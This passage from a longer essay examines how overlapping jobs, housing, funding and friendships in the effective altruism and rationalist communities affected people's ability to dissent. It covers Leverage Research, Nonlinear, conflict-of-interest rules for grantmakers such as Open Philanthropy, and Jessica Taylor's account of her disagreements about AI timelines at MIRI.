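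Tee Barnett's working group told him that he was unintentionally passing harmful mental content to its members, and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the group. Because Leverage consisted of many small teams, he could do this without giving up everything else. Brennan reports that Leverage also disliked firing people and moved them from group to group when they fit badly. This protected members' livelihoods, but it also kept some people in a place that was harming them and others near people they were hurting.

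The break-up began on June 30, 2019, when Anders gathered everyone in the building and told them that the wider network of groups around Leverage no longer worked. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism before joining Leverage that year to handle its communications, said in November 2019 that the teams had become hard to coordinate and that many staff did not want the stronger central management that would have fixed this. Crotteau told Laurenson that many people did not believe the break-up was happening until they had to hand back their building keys and could no longer use the gym. Several groups kept working in the building until the lease ended in early 2020, but people with different projects and different views of the research faced the same deadline.

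Anders published the findings of Leverage's internal inquiry in April 2022. The report attributed many of the negative experiences to the difficulty of psychological self-improvement and to life in a complex, emotionally intense project with "difficult social elements". The inquiry had contacted everyone from the original organization, but the report acknowledged that some declined to talk, possibly including those with the worst experiences. Dama and Crotteau, who took part, told Laurenson they felt it had "whitewashed" what happened. Leverage had a conflict of interest in investigating itself, and without the missing accounts the report is a poor guide to how common serious harm was. But it does show that even Leverage agreed that the social arrangements had contributed to the negative experiences.

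Laurenson's history also has weaknesses. She is a close friend of Dama's and gave a toast at his wedding to Crotteau. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, she writes that she also worked briefly and without pay with Anders on a project to help former members tell their stories. David Morris, in *Crying Through the Walls*, a fierce attack on the history, calls it propaganda because Laurenson took a $35,000 grant from a fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of Leverage. Laurenson disclosed the grant and the friendship, and hired professional fact-checkers. Her sympathies make her account of the members' motives less reliable than her account of leases and visas, which does not flatter Leverage.

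Leverage is good evidence that a person's job, home and friends can all depend on one organization. It is much weaker evidence about dissent from the shared view of AI risk, because most members had decided early on that nobody could do AI research safely, and they worked on other subjects. Their most bitter disagreements were about psychology and each other.

### Nonlinear

Nonlinear's founders and a few staff lived, worked and traveled together, moving between rented houses in several countries. The household was not based in the Bay Area.

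In September 2023 Ben Pace of Lightcone published the complaints of two former Nonlinear staff members, whom he called Alice and Chloe. They said Nonlinear paid for their housing, food and travel but gave them little or no cash beyond a stipend of about $1,000 a month. They also said they felt isolated from friends and family, found it hard to negotiate pay, and feared retaliation if they spoke about their time there. Pace believed Nonlinear had treated them badly. He had talked to the founders before publishing, and he paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each for the time and risk of coming forward.

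Nonlinear's founders denied mistreating them. Their reply that December included messages and other records that, they argued, showed many of the complaints were false or misleading. They said Chloe had knowingly accepted a package in which housing and travel were worth far more than the cash, that both women had been free to see friends and family, and that Chloe's boyfriend had traveled with the group for part of her time there. They also objected that Pace had refused to wait a week for them to gather evidence.

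The disagreement over pay is partly about how much a benefit in kind is worth. A room in a rented house may cost the employer several thousand dollars a month, but an employee can't save that money, send it home or use it as a deposit on an apartment. Someone who saves all of a $1,000 monthly stipend has $6,000 after six months, and may need most of that for a flight and a first month's rent. So the founders could be right that the package was generous, and the staff could also be right that they had little money to leave with. This doesn't settle the other disputes, such as who said what about seeing family, which depend on particular messages and memories.

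### Rules about living with colleagues

Some effective altruists have proposed that employees not live with their employers, and a few would discourage colleagues from sharing a home at all. Brennan advises people worried about joining a dysfunctional group to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends who aren't rationalists, and to be wary of demanding groups when they have nowhere else to go.

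When members debated the idea on effective altruism's online forum, one opponent guessed that a universal ban on living with other effective altruists, including colleagues, would cost the movement many thousands of dollars a month in extra rent and office space. The opponent also expected more loneliness, longer commutes and eventually less money for people dying in poor countries, and wanted supporters to estimate these less visible effects before creating any rule. A supporter of some restrictions replied that estimating them would be pointless, because the damage from a scandal could range from nothing to a disaster on the scale of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose 2022 collapse disgraced one of the movement's largest donors. The opponent answered that if nobody could estimate the harms and benefits, people should decide for themselves.

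The answer is somewhat persuasive for two friends of equal rank who want to share an apartment. It is less so when one employs the other, because a new employee who dislikes the arrangement may not feel free to say so. The savings also depend on location. One participant in the debate, who rented with people from other workplaces in an expensive city, would lose nothing under a ban. Another would refuse a job that involved living with the boss in a house that doubled as the office, but would take one in a cheaper country with an apartment of their own. Shared housing can therefore deter good applicants even if it saves the employer rent.

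A middle position emerged from the same debate. One member argued that anyone must be able to quit and still have a place to stay, and that no calculation about money saved for charity should override this. The opponent of the ban did not see how an absolute duty of this kind could guide the use of limited money. But the opponent did want people in the movement to feel able to push back against a boss, because of the good this would do, and suggested cheap ways to make it possible:

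- Employees should rent directly from a landlord where possible, and not through someone they work with.
- An employee who lives rent-free in the employer's housing should have the right to stay for about three months after resigning or being fired.
- A common fund could guarantee severance pay to people who leave jobs in the movement.
- Effective altruists should live with people from outside the movement when the choice is otherwise equal.

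Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from dysfunctional groups inside and outside the rationalist community, told Brennan she had seen the same organization treat some people very well and others very badly. A major difference, she said, was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave: "There isn't a substitute for a good BATNA." A BATNA is the best alternative a person has if negotiations fail. A guaranteed room improves that alternative even for someone who never moves out, because a manager can no longer rely on the fear of homelessness to end an argument.

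The guarantee would have worked better in some places than in others. Nonlinear's staff would have needed cash and a ticket home more than they needed three extra months in a house the group was about to leave. A foreign employee at Leverage could have kept the room and still had to leave the country, because people on the most common American work visas generally have at most 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor. The San Francisco house had no employer to give the guarantee, so any protection would have had to come from the lease or an agreement among the residents.

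An employer also cannot guarantee a friendship or a relationship. In the earlier example, a researcher with four linked supports and a 20% chance of losing them all faced an expected harm of 3.2. If her home is safe but she could still lose her job, partner and friends together, the worst outcome causes 9 units of harm instead of 16, and the expected harm falls to 1.8.

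## Funders, employers and romantic partners who are the same people

A researcher who quits a nonprofit still needs a new job, even if she has three months of free housing. If she had quarreled with a large company, she could apply to its competitors. But many of the AI safety nonprofits that might hire her rely on grants from the same foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A good programmer has other options, while someone who organizes conferences or runs a small charity may have only two or three potential funders.

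Personal ties affect who gets that money partly through informal references. Grantmakers ask people who know the applicants, and in a small field some of those people are the grantmakers' friends. One commenter on *Why People Use Burner Accounts* (2023), an anonymous post on effective altruism's online forum, recalled grantmakers asking for opinions of applicants, and thought this obviously favored friends of friends. Partly because of such entanglements, the commenter had turned down a part-time grantmaking job, chosen not to live in Berkeley and generally avoided dating within the movement.

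References are informative because a former colleague knows whether an applicant finishes what she starts. But the applicant can't tell whom a grantmaker will ask, so her safest course is to offend nobody. This can affect how people behave outside work. In *Power dynamics between people in EA*, Wise (2022) told senior effective altruists that junior people often correctly feel they are being assessed as future hires or grantees, so that "every lunch feels a bit like a job interview." Other newcomers don't realize they are being assessed. A reader who had recently started a full-time project replied that at some social events more than half the guests were professional stakeholders.

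Wise also observed that junior people shape their opinions to fit what they think senior people believe or want to hear, sometimes without knowing it. She advised senior people to ask for others' thoughts before giving their own, and to thank anyone who disagrees with them. Besides managers and grantmakers, her list of powerful people included those grantmakers listen to, those who can keep someone out of a party or an office, and those a newcomer once looked up to.

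### The house on Delano Avenue

In 2016 Dario Amodei, an AI researcher at Google, lived in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Daniela was an executive at the payments company Stripe, and Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin described the household in a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which To Vima republished. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and a friend of Daniela's from Stripe, also spent time there. He had already tried and failed to recruit Dario and another housemate for OpenAI's founding team.

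One day early that year, Brockman, Dario Amodei and Karnofsky, who all expected AI to transform daily life, argued about what to tell the public. Brockman thought AI developers should warn all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that broadcasting the most bullish predictions was a good idea, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that the two men didn't want the public to know what was happening. Years later he saw the argument as an early sign of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, the rival company that the Amodeis helped to found.

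They went on to work together despite the disagreement. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and stayed up late with Brockman training AI agents to play video games, and Brockman later recruited Daniela Amodei as well. This circle therefore does not seem to have punished every difference of opinion about AI. Still, the two men who shared a house took the same side, and the one who disagreed was a visitor. They also all accepted that AI might transform the world, and were arguing about whom to warn. The episode is good evidence that friends in this network could argue about strategy, but it doesn't show much about how they would have treated someone who thought the whole concern was mistaken.

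In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. As part of the deal, Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The announcement disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

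Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organizations that best fitted its plans, based largely on its technical advisers' views. It did not say which advisers, so readers couldn't tell whether the two who worked at OpenAI had helped to assess their own employer. It also did not mention anyone stepping aside from the decision. It did disclose an earlier disagreement with OpenAI over whether distributing AI widely would make it safer, and it expected more disagreements. It listed the existing informal relationships as an advantage because they would help it and OpenAI communicate.

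None of this shows that the relationships led to the grant. Open Philanthropy predicted that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on risk, which was a shrewd judgment in 2017. But a biased process can still produce a good decision, and outsiders had no way to tell whether the relationships had influenced this one.

Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). For part of that time OpenAI employed both his wife and his brother-in-law, so an employee's complaint to the board about either of them would have gone to a relative. Hagey and Jin do not report that he used his position to help them. In late 2020 the Amodeis and nearly a dozen colleagues left to found Anthropic, over concerns about safety and after years of conflict about power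 and credit. Because they left together, each of them kept many of the same colleagues, unlike someone who resigns alone.

Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), filed for its planned public offering. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, after a period at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His Harvard affiliate profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, describes his main work as designing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful AI models. When he was hired, Anthropic told Mathews and Goldman that he reported to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer.

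Anthropic's leaders may soon be major funders too. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the seven have promised to give away most of their wealth. If some of it goes to AI safety nonprofits, people who criticize Anthropic may one day have to ask its founders for money. New donors would also make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, unless they all relied on the same few advisers.

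People also move between funder and company. Carlsmith (2025) announced such a move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent almost seven years at the foundation, where he led research on how soon and how dangerously AI might advance, and was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anyone at a funder who might want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, apart from any friendships there.

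### Counting the conflicts

Conflicts of interest can become common in a small field. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a grantmaker has close ties to 12 of the 300 other people in the field, and that 40 of the 300 apply for grants. If everyone is equally likely to apply, an average of 1.6 applications (40 × 12/300) will come from people close to the grantmaker, and there is about an 83% chance of at least one.

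An applicant may also be the partner or best friend of one of those 12. If each of the 12 adds five or six new people, the total reaches about 80, and the expected number of conflicted applications rises to about 10.7, more than a quarter of all applications. The total grows more slowly if the 12 are friends with one another, because they share many friends. The grantmaker may then have fewer conflicts, but each conflicted applicant is likely to be connected to the grantmaker through several people.

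Polyamory increases the number of people with whom a grantmaker may have a conflict of interest. A monogamous grantmaker has one partner, who has no other partners. A polyamorous grantmaker with two partners, each of whom has two other partners, has six people to consider. Someone with five siblings likewise has more potential conflicts than an only child, and people don't usually think worse of them for it. Monogamous people who date within a small field also accumulate potential conflicts through former partners. An applicant may feel awkward even when everyone behaves well. Wise reports that some effective altruists were uncomfortable applying to their partner's partner for money.

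Adding grantmakers helps if they know different people. The next table shows the expected number of the same 40 applications for which every available grantmaker has a conflict, assuming their circles are unrelated.

| Available grantmakers | If only the 12 close ties count | If all 80 people count |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.6 | 10.7 |
| Two | 0.06 | 2.8 |
| Three | Less than 0.01 | 0.8 |

Colleagues who share an office and go to the same parties have overlapping social circles. If all three reviewers knew the same 80 people, 10.7 applications would still have no independent reviewer. Adding one reviewer from another city could then help more than adding two from Berkeley. Most of these conflicts would be mild, since few people would bend a decision for a friend's housemate.

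### Disclosure and recusal

Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* allows grants that involve personal connections, because the foundation believes that refusing all of them would mean missing some of the best grants. Staff who investigate grants must disclose relevant relationships to the people who approve the grants. The foundation used to publish many of these disclosures. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI announcement, it stopped publishing them by default and removed most of the old ones, because it thought some needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant.

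The privacy concern is serious. A public note that a grantmaker is dating an applicant also reveals the relationship to the applicant's parents, colleagues and former partners. Strangers may then attribute a grant the applicant earned to the relationship. But if the foundation doesn't publish these relationships, outsiders have to trust it to handle conflicts properly. Hamish Hobbs, commenting on another funder's proposed rules, argued that much of the potential damage comes from people losing trust in a process, and less from real misuse of power. He suggested asking whether the customers of an average pub would find the arrangement legitimate or fishy.

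The foundation does publish an outline of its internal rules. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* has grant investigators keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, mentors and others whose interests might overlap with their grants. The legal team then decides how to handle each conflict. Telling the other people approving the grant may be enough, or the investigator may have to hand the application to an independent reviewer or recuse themselves. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps this system. It also generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, as Karnofsky did in 2017, and encourages them to consider observing meetings instead.

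Under both versions, the remedy depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, and a small fund may not have one. The Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists set up to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, faced this problem when one of its managers posted draft rules for comment as *Request for feedback* (2020).

| Fund member's tie to the applicant | Proposed rule |
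|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual partner, now or within the past year | Grounds for recusal |
| Close family member | Grounds for recusal |
| Partner in a substantial relationship that ended earlier | May vote, but the fund discloses the tie publicly if it makes the grant |
| Partner's partner | The same |
| Housemate | The same |
| Friend, with no shared home or romance | No disclosure required unless the friendship is close |

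One reader thought the draft too lax and wanted close friends and active collaborators to recuse themselves. The manager replied that usually only one member investigated each grant, and often nobody else had the necessary expertise. Applications were much less likely to succeed when that member withdrew, so strict rules would punish applicants for getting to know grantmakers. Another reader saw little harm in recusal, because the member could still pass on information while the others voted. The manager had never seen a group do this successfully. If the manager is right, that supports finding a second expert as much as it supports letting housemates vote.

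Jeff Kaufman, who is married to Wise, argued in February 2023 that consent can't settle such a conflict, because much of the harm falls on people outside the relationship. In his example, a grantmaker is sleeping with someone who runs an organization that might receive a grant, and both are self-aware, confident and well-intentioned. Other applicants might still feel pressure to sleep with grantmakers, donors might doubt the grantmaker's judgment, and people with bad motives might seek grantmaking jobs. A large funder can give the application to another grantmaker. A small funder with only one grantmaker in the area may have to refuse to fund the organization, lose the grantmaker or expect the grantmaker to forgo the relationship. Kaufman thought all these options had significant downsides, and he did not claim to know what the rules should be.

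Some effective altruists objected that consenting adults' relationships were none of the community's business. One was happy for companies to have rules about relationships but saw the community as a group of friends. Another answered that companies and groups of friends are hard to separate in a movement where people are always starting new projects.

In *COI policies for grantmakers*, Wise (2023) recommended that grantmakers not date anyone they have funded, except possibly after time has passed and their roles have changed. She thought grantmakers should disclose when an applicant is a friend or housemate but need not withdraw. To protect privacy, a funder could let grantmakers declare a conflict and step aside without explaining it. It should also tell applicants with a serious tie to a grantmaker that someone else will decide their future applications, so that nobody starts or stays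 in a relationship for the sake of a grant. In the earlier worked example, this rule would reduce the correlation between losing a partner and losing an income.

Recusal is less convincing when a senior person steps aside. A junior colleague who takes over an application from the boss's spouse knows that the boss decides on promotions. In the debate under *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, one participant therefore thought that a strong conflict should disqualify everyone who reports to the conflicted person, and that an outsider should sometimes decide. If the head of a foundation has the conflict, as happened in 2017, that rule would disqualify the whole staff.

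Another participant proposed that funders refuse to support any organization that employed the partner of one of their staff. Someone then checked the rules of the Carnegie and Gates foundations and the guidance of the National Council of Nonprofits. All three required disclosure and, in some cases, recusal, but none banned the funding. Someone also pointed out that a grantee would have to ask job candidates whether they were involved with any of the funder's 80 employees, while the funder would have to ask its staff about some 10,000 people at organizations it worked with. The proposer withdrew the complete ban but still thought recusal was too weak in some cases.

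Rules against favoritism can also hurt the less powerful partner. Wise warned that a senior person anxious to be fair may treat a partner worse than other applicants, and that the partner may not apply at all for fear of seeming to take advantage. She described two people considering a relationship, one of whom worked at a main funder of the field the other planned to enter. The funder's policy was for the senior person to withdraw from the decision, and Wise offered to help the junior one look for money elsewhere, though such an offer helps much less in a field with few funders.

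Applicants also need to know the rules to notice when someone breaks them. *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* pointed out that the website of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, repeatedly mentioned a conflict-of-interest policy without linking to one. Rethink Priorities had offered its policy only on request, and shared it in reply to the post.

### Why some critics hid their names

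In early 2023 effective altruists argued about critics who posted from "burner" accounts, which people create to hide their identity and often abandon afterward. *The Ethics of Posting* distinguishes these from accounts under a lasting pseudonym. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* argued that if critics had good reason to hide, the community should fix whatever they feared, but it also accused some critics of cowardice.

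Someone who worked for an organization that received significant funding from Open Philanthropy wrote *Why People Use Burner Accounts* anonymously. The writer believed that some groups, especially in the Bay Area, kept blacklists, and feared that questioning a grant could lead to the organization losing its funding. The writer hoped that Open Philanthropy had no blacklist, but thought that even a 1% to 20% chance that it did was too great a risk for someone who had to earn a living.

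The post contained little proof of blacklists, and the writer removed one anecdote about them on request. The writer also claimed that a funder had rescued a conference from debt after the event, but retracted this when the organizers replied that all the grants had been approved beforehand.

Many commenters suggested that the fear was exaggerated. One open critic of the movement had never suffered for it but knew others who had. The possible reasons he gave for the difference included his careful wording, ethical views close to those of senior people, and being a white man with technical skills who worked in AI safety. A self-described leftist who lacked most of these advantages also reported no harm. Another commenter believed that blacklists were usually for people who had committed assault or were otherwise dangerous. Someone who thought hiring in the movement was fairly free of politics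 still expected that asking difficult questions would affect a person's chances of getting jobs and grants. One user of a burner account wrote that people usually used them to avoid an annoying argument, and less often because they feared retribution.

Sarah Levin told the writer to speak openly despite the risk, or to leave for work that didn't depend on money the writer considered dirty. Levin had ended relationships with funders for similar reasons and reported that the organization was doing fine. Someone else in the debate objected that this advice puts the burden on one person when everybody benefits. Anonymity also has a drawback, because readers can't tell whether five complaints come from five people or one.

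Vague rejections make such suspicions hard to settle. The writer reported that a friend had been refused a scholarship for not being "truth-seeking enough", and suspected that such phrases could disguise personal dislike. A commenter who doubted the blacklists agreed that the phrases were often empty, and wanted people to name the specific flaw, such as a habit of making false claims. An applicant can check a specific criticism against her own work, but if the reason is vague she may suspect revenge, and a funder who acted in good faith will find it hard to convince her otherwise.

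Nobody identified a grant that a critic had lost, so the exchange is much better evidence that critics expected to be penalized than that they were. The complaints were mainly about funders, favoritism and attitudes to diversity, not about whether AI is dangerous. Wise's experience suggests that the fear extends beyond a few anonymous writers. She wrote in *Power dynamics between people in EA* that she had often passed on criticism anonymously for people who worried about their future jobs or funding. But her employer, the Centre for Effective Altruism, receives significant funding from Open Philanthropy, which might deter people from bringing her complaints about that funder.

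## Jessica Taylor's account of disagreeing about AI at MIRI

Unlike the anonymous critics of early 2023, Jessica Taylor disagreed with her colleagues about AI itself, and eventually said so under her own name. She worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025) credits her with much of the research MIRI published in that decade. In October 2021, soon after Zoe Curzi's essay about Leverage, Taylor posted *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* on LessWrong. She wrote that she had kept quiet until then largely out of fear, and that the good reception of Curzi's essay had made it easier to speak.

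When Taylor finished her master's degree at Stanford, Google and MIRI offered her research jobs. MIRI paid less, but she thought its work mattered more for the future of the world, and she liked the people, who were trying to live by Yudkowsky's Sequences. She had heard that some outsiders considered MIRI a cult, but this didn't worry her much because she thought an unusual set of ideas could still be reasonable. She also met many of her lasting friends through MIRI, LessWrong and the wider community in Berkeley. In a later comment, she said she had really liked MIRI and CFAR in 2015 and 2016, but that things got bad in 2017.

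### Timelines and secrecy

At an AI conference at Asilomar, California, in early 2017, Taylor heard another attendee mention a "short timelines bug" that was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently convincing people that human-level AI would arrive in five to fifteen years, between 2022 and 2032. Leaders at MIRI and CFAR shortened their estimates too. One person noticed that his estimates only ever got shorter, so he decided to make the whole change at once. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since anyone who can predict which way their opinion will move should already have moved it. But estimates can also drift in one direction because a person keeps talking to the same few persuasive people.

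Taylor thought human-level AI probably would not come soon. AI progress since then has favored the shorter forecasts, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2017.

She also disagreed about secrecy. As timelines shortened, MIRI began to keep much of its research secret, even internally. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might then have to admit that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to tell an executive about their work, and the executive could connect people with similar projects. Taylor learned almost nothing about the secret projects. In December 2021 she published a long follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, whose title refers to information that could do harm if it spreads. She wrote there that she had accepted that secrecy could have benefits, but had thought MIRI was putting it ahead of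 making progress at a decent pace.

Some readers found it absurd or damaging for coworkers to keep secrets from each other. One commenter replied that such rules are routine in government and military work, where even people with a security clearance may discuss classified matters only with those who need to know. The comparison fits MIRI's rule about projects, but it applies less well to what bothered Taylor most. Missile engineers know that missiles exist and are dangerous, whereas Taylor and her colleagues at MIRI disagreed about, among other things, whether anyone was close to knowing how to build a dangerous AI, and the facts that might have settled the question were secret.

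### How people responded to her disagreement

Taylor reports that people tried hard to convince her that human-level AI was coming soon. On its own this is hardly an abuse, since colleagues who believe that everyone may die within twenty years will naturally argue with someone who doubts it. But she says they also told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract and without describing any new algorithm. That made it harder for her to continue the argument, since making her case might itself do harm.

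Someone in the community told Taylor that if she doubted short timelines, she must think she was better than Eliezer Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how to reason. She took this as an accusation that she was claiming to be very special. She later added a correction that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of arguing. She doesn't say that the speaker worked for MIRI, so the remark is evidence more about the social circle than about her employer.

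The argument has some force, but it proves less than the speaker supposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and Taylor does so 60% of the time. If they disagree and nothing else is known, she has about a 27% chance of being right. But if three other people as reliable as Taylor have each independently reached her conclusion, the chance rises to about 56%. She can then reasonably disagree with the expert while admitting that he is the better judge. The calculation depends on the judgments being independent, so ten colleagues who believe in short timelines only because they trust the expert add no evidence for his view.

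Taylor had also wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. People discouraged her, saying that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists would make AI come sooner and therefore be more dangerous. She says the post would have resembled forecasting work she published later, and invites readers to judge how dangerous that work is.

This is the clearest example in her account of a doubt about AI that stayed unpublished, but the objection applied to other views about AI too. According to *Occupational Infohazards*, MIRI encouraged her to think very carefully about the harm of publishing anything about AI, including when it might arrive. A researcher who expected it within five years could have received the same advice. The advice was probably harder on skeptics, because MIRI's leaders could argue for short timelines with their staff in private, while a skeptical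 employee might have found more allies among outside readers. The reason for silence also assumed part of what was in dispute, because if human-level AI was many decades away, one blog post was unlikely to make much difference to when people built it.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI and was Taylor's boss, told her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already public and that someone just had to put them together. By her account, he wouldn't explain how because doing so would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out herself and said it was within her abilities. She compared this to a machine learning class whose final project is a working human-level AI, with no hints allowed. Soares replied that he had not meant to say the tools probably already existed, and had not thought either of them was likely to produce a workable design. Taylor added his reply to her post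 but still thought her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

If Soares's explanation is right, he was setting an ambitious exercise, and Taylor took it as a claim to secret knowledge. In an ordinary research group, they might have cleared this up over lunch with colleagues, but at MIRI Taylor had been told to be careful about that kind of conversation.

Taylor was working with Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become one of its critics. She writes that Anna Salamon, who then ran CFAR, objected that he was leading someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". As Taylor understood it, Salamon feared that people who no longer agreed on a leader would lose motivation. Salamon said years later that she had worried about bias, because Vassar was giving people reasons to think less of Yudkowsky but none to think more of him. In both accounts, someone with authority saw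 private doubts about Yudkowsky as a problem for the group. Brennan's observation that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him may also be true, because a leader can enjoy arguments that his allies would rather avoid.

Taylor feared that people would think she was crazy and push her aside for her strange philosophical ideas, even though she believed that solving AI safety would take some strange philosophy. She noticed people using the word "crazy" more often as she and her friends began to suspect large problems in their social scene. Her fear therefore seems to have come more from criticizing the community than from her AI timelines.

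### Friends, a housemate and family

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor writes that she and many others spent most of their social lives inside the community. They spent much of that time "debugging", in which one person helps another find and change unhelpful habits of thought. Some of her most important friendships, including one with a housemate, grew largely out of a shared interest in this kind of self-improvement. There was little separation between work and the rest of life, which she says had both advantages and drawbacks.

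Meanwhile she grew more distant from old friends and family, who did not understand why her work was so important. After she left the scene, she found it easier to talk to people outside it, though it was still hard to explain why she expected her work to matter so much. Her earlier distance from friends and family probably made the scene harder to leave, but she attributes that distance to belief in the mission rather than to pressure from anyone to cut people off.

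Debugging could also turn a disagreement into a personal problem. Salamon did a lot of it with other people, and Taylor heard that CFAR sometimes mixed it with discussions of staff conflicts, which could end with someone leaving. When a colleague calls someone defensive, that person can't easily disagree without seeming defensive. Taylor does not say that anyone debugged her about AI timelines.

She also doesn't report that her housemate or any friend threatened to cut ties with her over her views on AI, or that MIRI cut her pay or fired her for them. She left MIRI in June 2017. Several of her friends shared her doubts about the institutions, and she later described herself as a "dissident" that year who tried to gather people into a splinter group. Her overlapping ties therefore gave her allies as well as people she might offend. A researcher whose only friends were colleagues loyal to MIRI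 would have been in a weaker position.

A few months after leaving, Taylor had what she calls a psychotic break, which involved psychedelics. She believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed large parts of the world. She connects this to more than a year in a setting that encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post about AI could destroy everything. Friends from the same circle looked after her at home for about a week before she went to a psychiatric hospital.

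Bloomberg described the breakdown in a 2023 article, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *abuse in lesswrong and rationalist communities in bloomberg*. Bloomberg called Taylor a MIRI employee and stressed that her job had sometimes involved imagining AI torture scenarios. By Taylor's own dates, she had left MIRI before the breakdown. A commenter on the post wrote that parts of Bloomberg's article were misleading or left out important context.

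### Scott Alexander's reply

The most influential response came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read rationalist blogger. He wrote that Taylor belonged to a circle around Vassar, and blamed that circle for much of the harm she had attributed to MIRI and CFAR, including her own breakdown. He said Vassar and his friends taught people to see the two organizations as hopelessly corrupt and encouraged them to take drugs. He admitted that he had no hard evidence for all of this and that he did not think Vassar meant to hurt anyone.

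Alexander later spoke to Vassar, who disagreed with his assessment, and added an update to his comment that considerably softened the charge. The two agreed that the problems had been concentrated in one part of the rationalist social network around 2017, and that Vassar had influenced some people there but may not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that some of the harmful ideas had started with Vassar and that he had passed them on without realizing their effect, which Vassar continued to deny.

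Taylor rejected the explanation. In *Occupational Infohazards* she wrote that she had tried psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, and that she already sensed something was wrong at work. She was relieved to discuss this with him and others. She named many influences on her state of mind, including friends, bosses and books, and attributed only a small minority of them to Vassar. She guessed, with great uncertainty, that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more than Vassar, but she thought the structure of the situation mattered more than any one person.

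This dispute is hard to judge from outside. People who are unhappy at work look for friends who will take their complaints seriously, and those friends can make the complaints grow. A psychiatrist who hears the same person named in several stories may reasonably suspect that person, but in a small community the best-connected members will be named in many stories. Taylor is the better witness to what happened to her, but not necessarily to what caused it.

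Alexander's comment addressed the causes of the breakdowns, not Taylor's report of how people at MIRI dealt with disagreement about AI. He did not deny that people had pressed her about timelines, that someone had invoked Yudkowsky's judgment against her, or that someone had warned her against publishing a forecast. If he was right about Vassar's circle, readers should be warier of her claims about other people's bad faith, but whether MIRI had a rule against asking colleagues about their projects does not depend on anyone's motives.

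Taylor had feared consequences for speaking, and his comment did cause her to lose some standing. Her post was warmly received at first, with a LessWrong score above 200 before he commented. By the time she published her follow-up two months later, the score had fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. Yudkowsky was among those who said that leaving Vassar out had made her post misleading. Readers seem to have been reacting to that omission rather than to her AI timelines. LessWrong's staff asked for her consent before testing a new voting system on the follow-up, and explained that they hoped it would help discussions like hers go better.

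### What other people at MIRI and CFAR remembered

Most of the staff who replied to Taylor's first post had worked at CFAR, and several resented that she treated CFAR and MIRI as one organization. Their replies are therefore less relevant to her disagreements at MIRI than to the surrounding social world.

The most detailed comparison is between two people's accounts of CFAR. In one, a pseudonymous writer claimed that when Salamon came to expect AI sooner, many employees and volunteers adopted her opinion almost overnight, and that she put substantial pressure on the team to act as if it were correct. The writer also said that the longer people stayed, the less they felt that family and friends outside could understand the world's problems.

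The other had worked at CFAR full-time from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran its main workshops for about two of those years. Their friendships and family relationships outside the Bay Area and both movements had "only broadened and strengthened" during that time. They had not experienced the pressure over timelines, but could not rule it out. They had several times seen Salamon try hard to stop people from fixing on her first impressions, and thought that colleagues who followed her judgment had done so freely, though they sometimes felt grumpy that ideas she found interesting got more attention than others.

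The former head of workshops, who later also worked at MIRI, wrote that Taylor's experience was very unlike theirs, which did not mean that her account was false. They suggested that a fairly secure position and some obliviousness to social cues might have shielded them from anxieties that junior staff felt. Another commenter thought both descriptions could be accurate if this person felt less social pressure than most. One employee's outside friendships show that work at CFAR did not inevitably isolate people, but not how many colleagues were closer to Taylor's situation.

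Salamon first replied that Taylor's post expressed her own views. Two colleagues objected that this would lead people to think MIRI and CFAR had been as bad as Leverage. One of them wrote that CFAR had never made staff promise not to speak badly of it, and that they criticized it much more often than they praised it. Salamon accepted that her reply had misled people. She agreed that Leverage in 2018 and 2019 sounded much worse, and that CFAR controlled what its staff said about it less than most organizations do. But she thought this colleague had understated how many people CFAR's debugging had affected and how badly it sometimes went.

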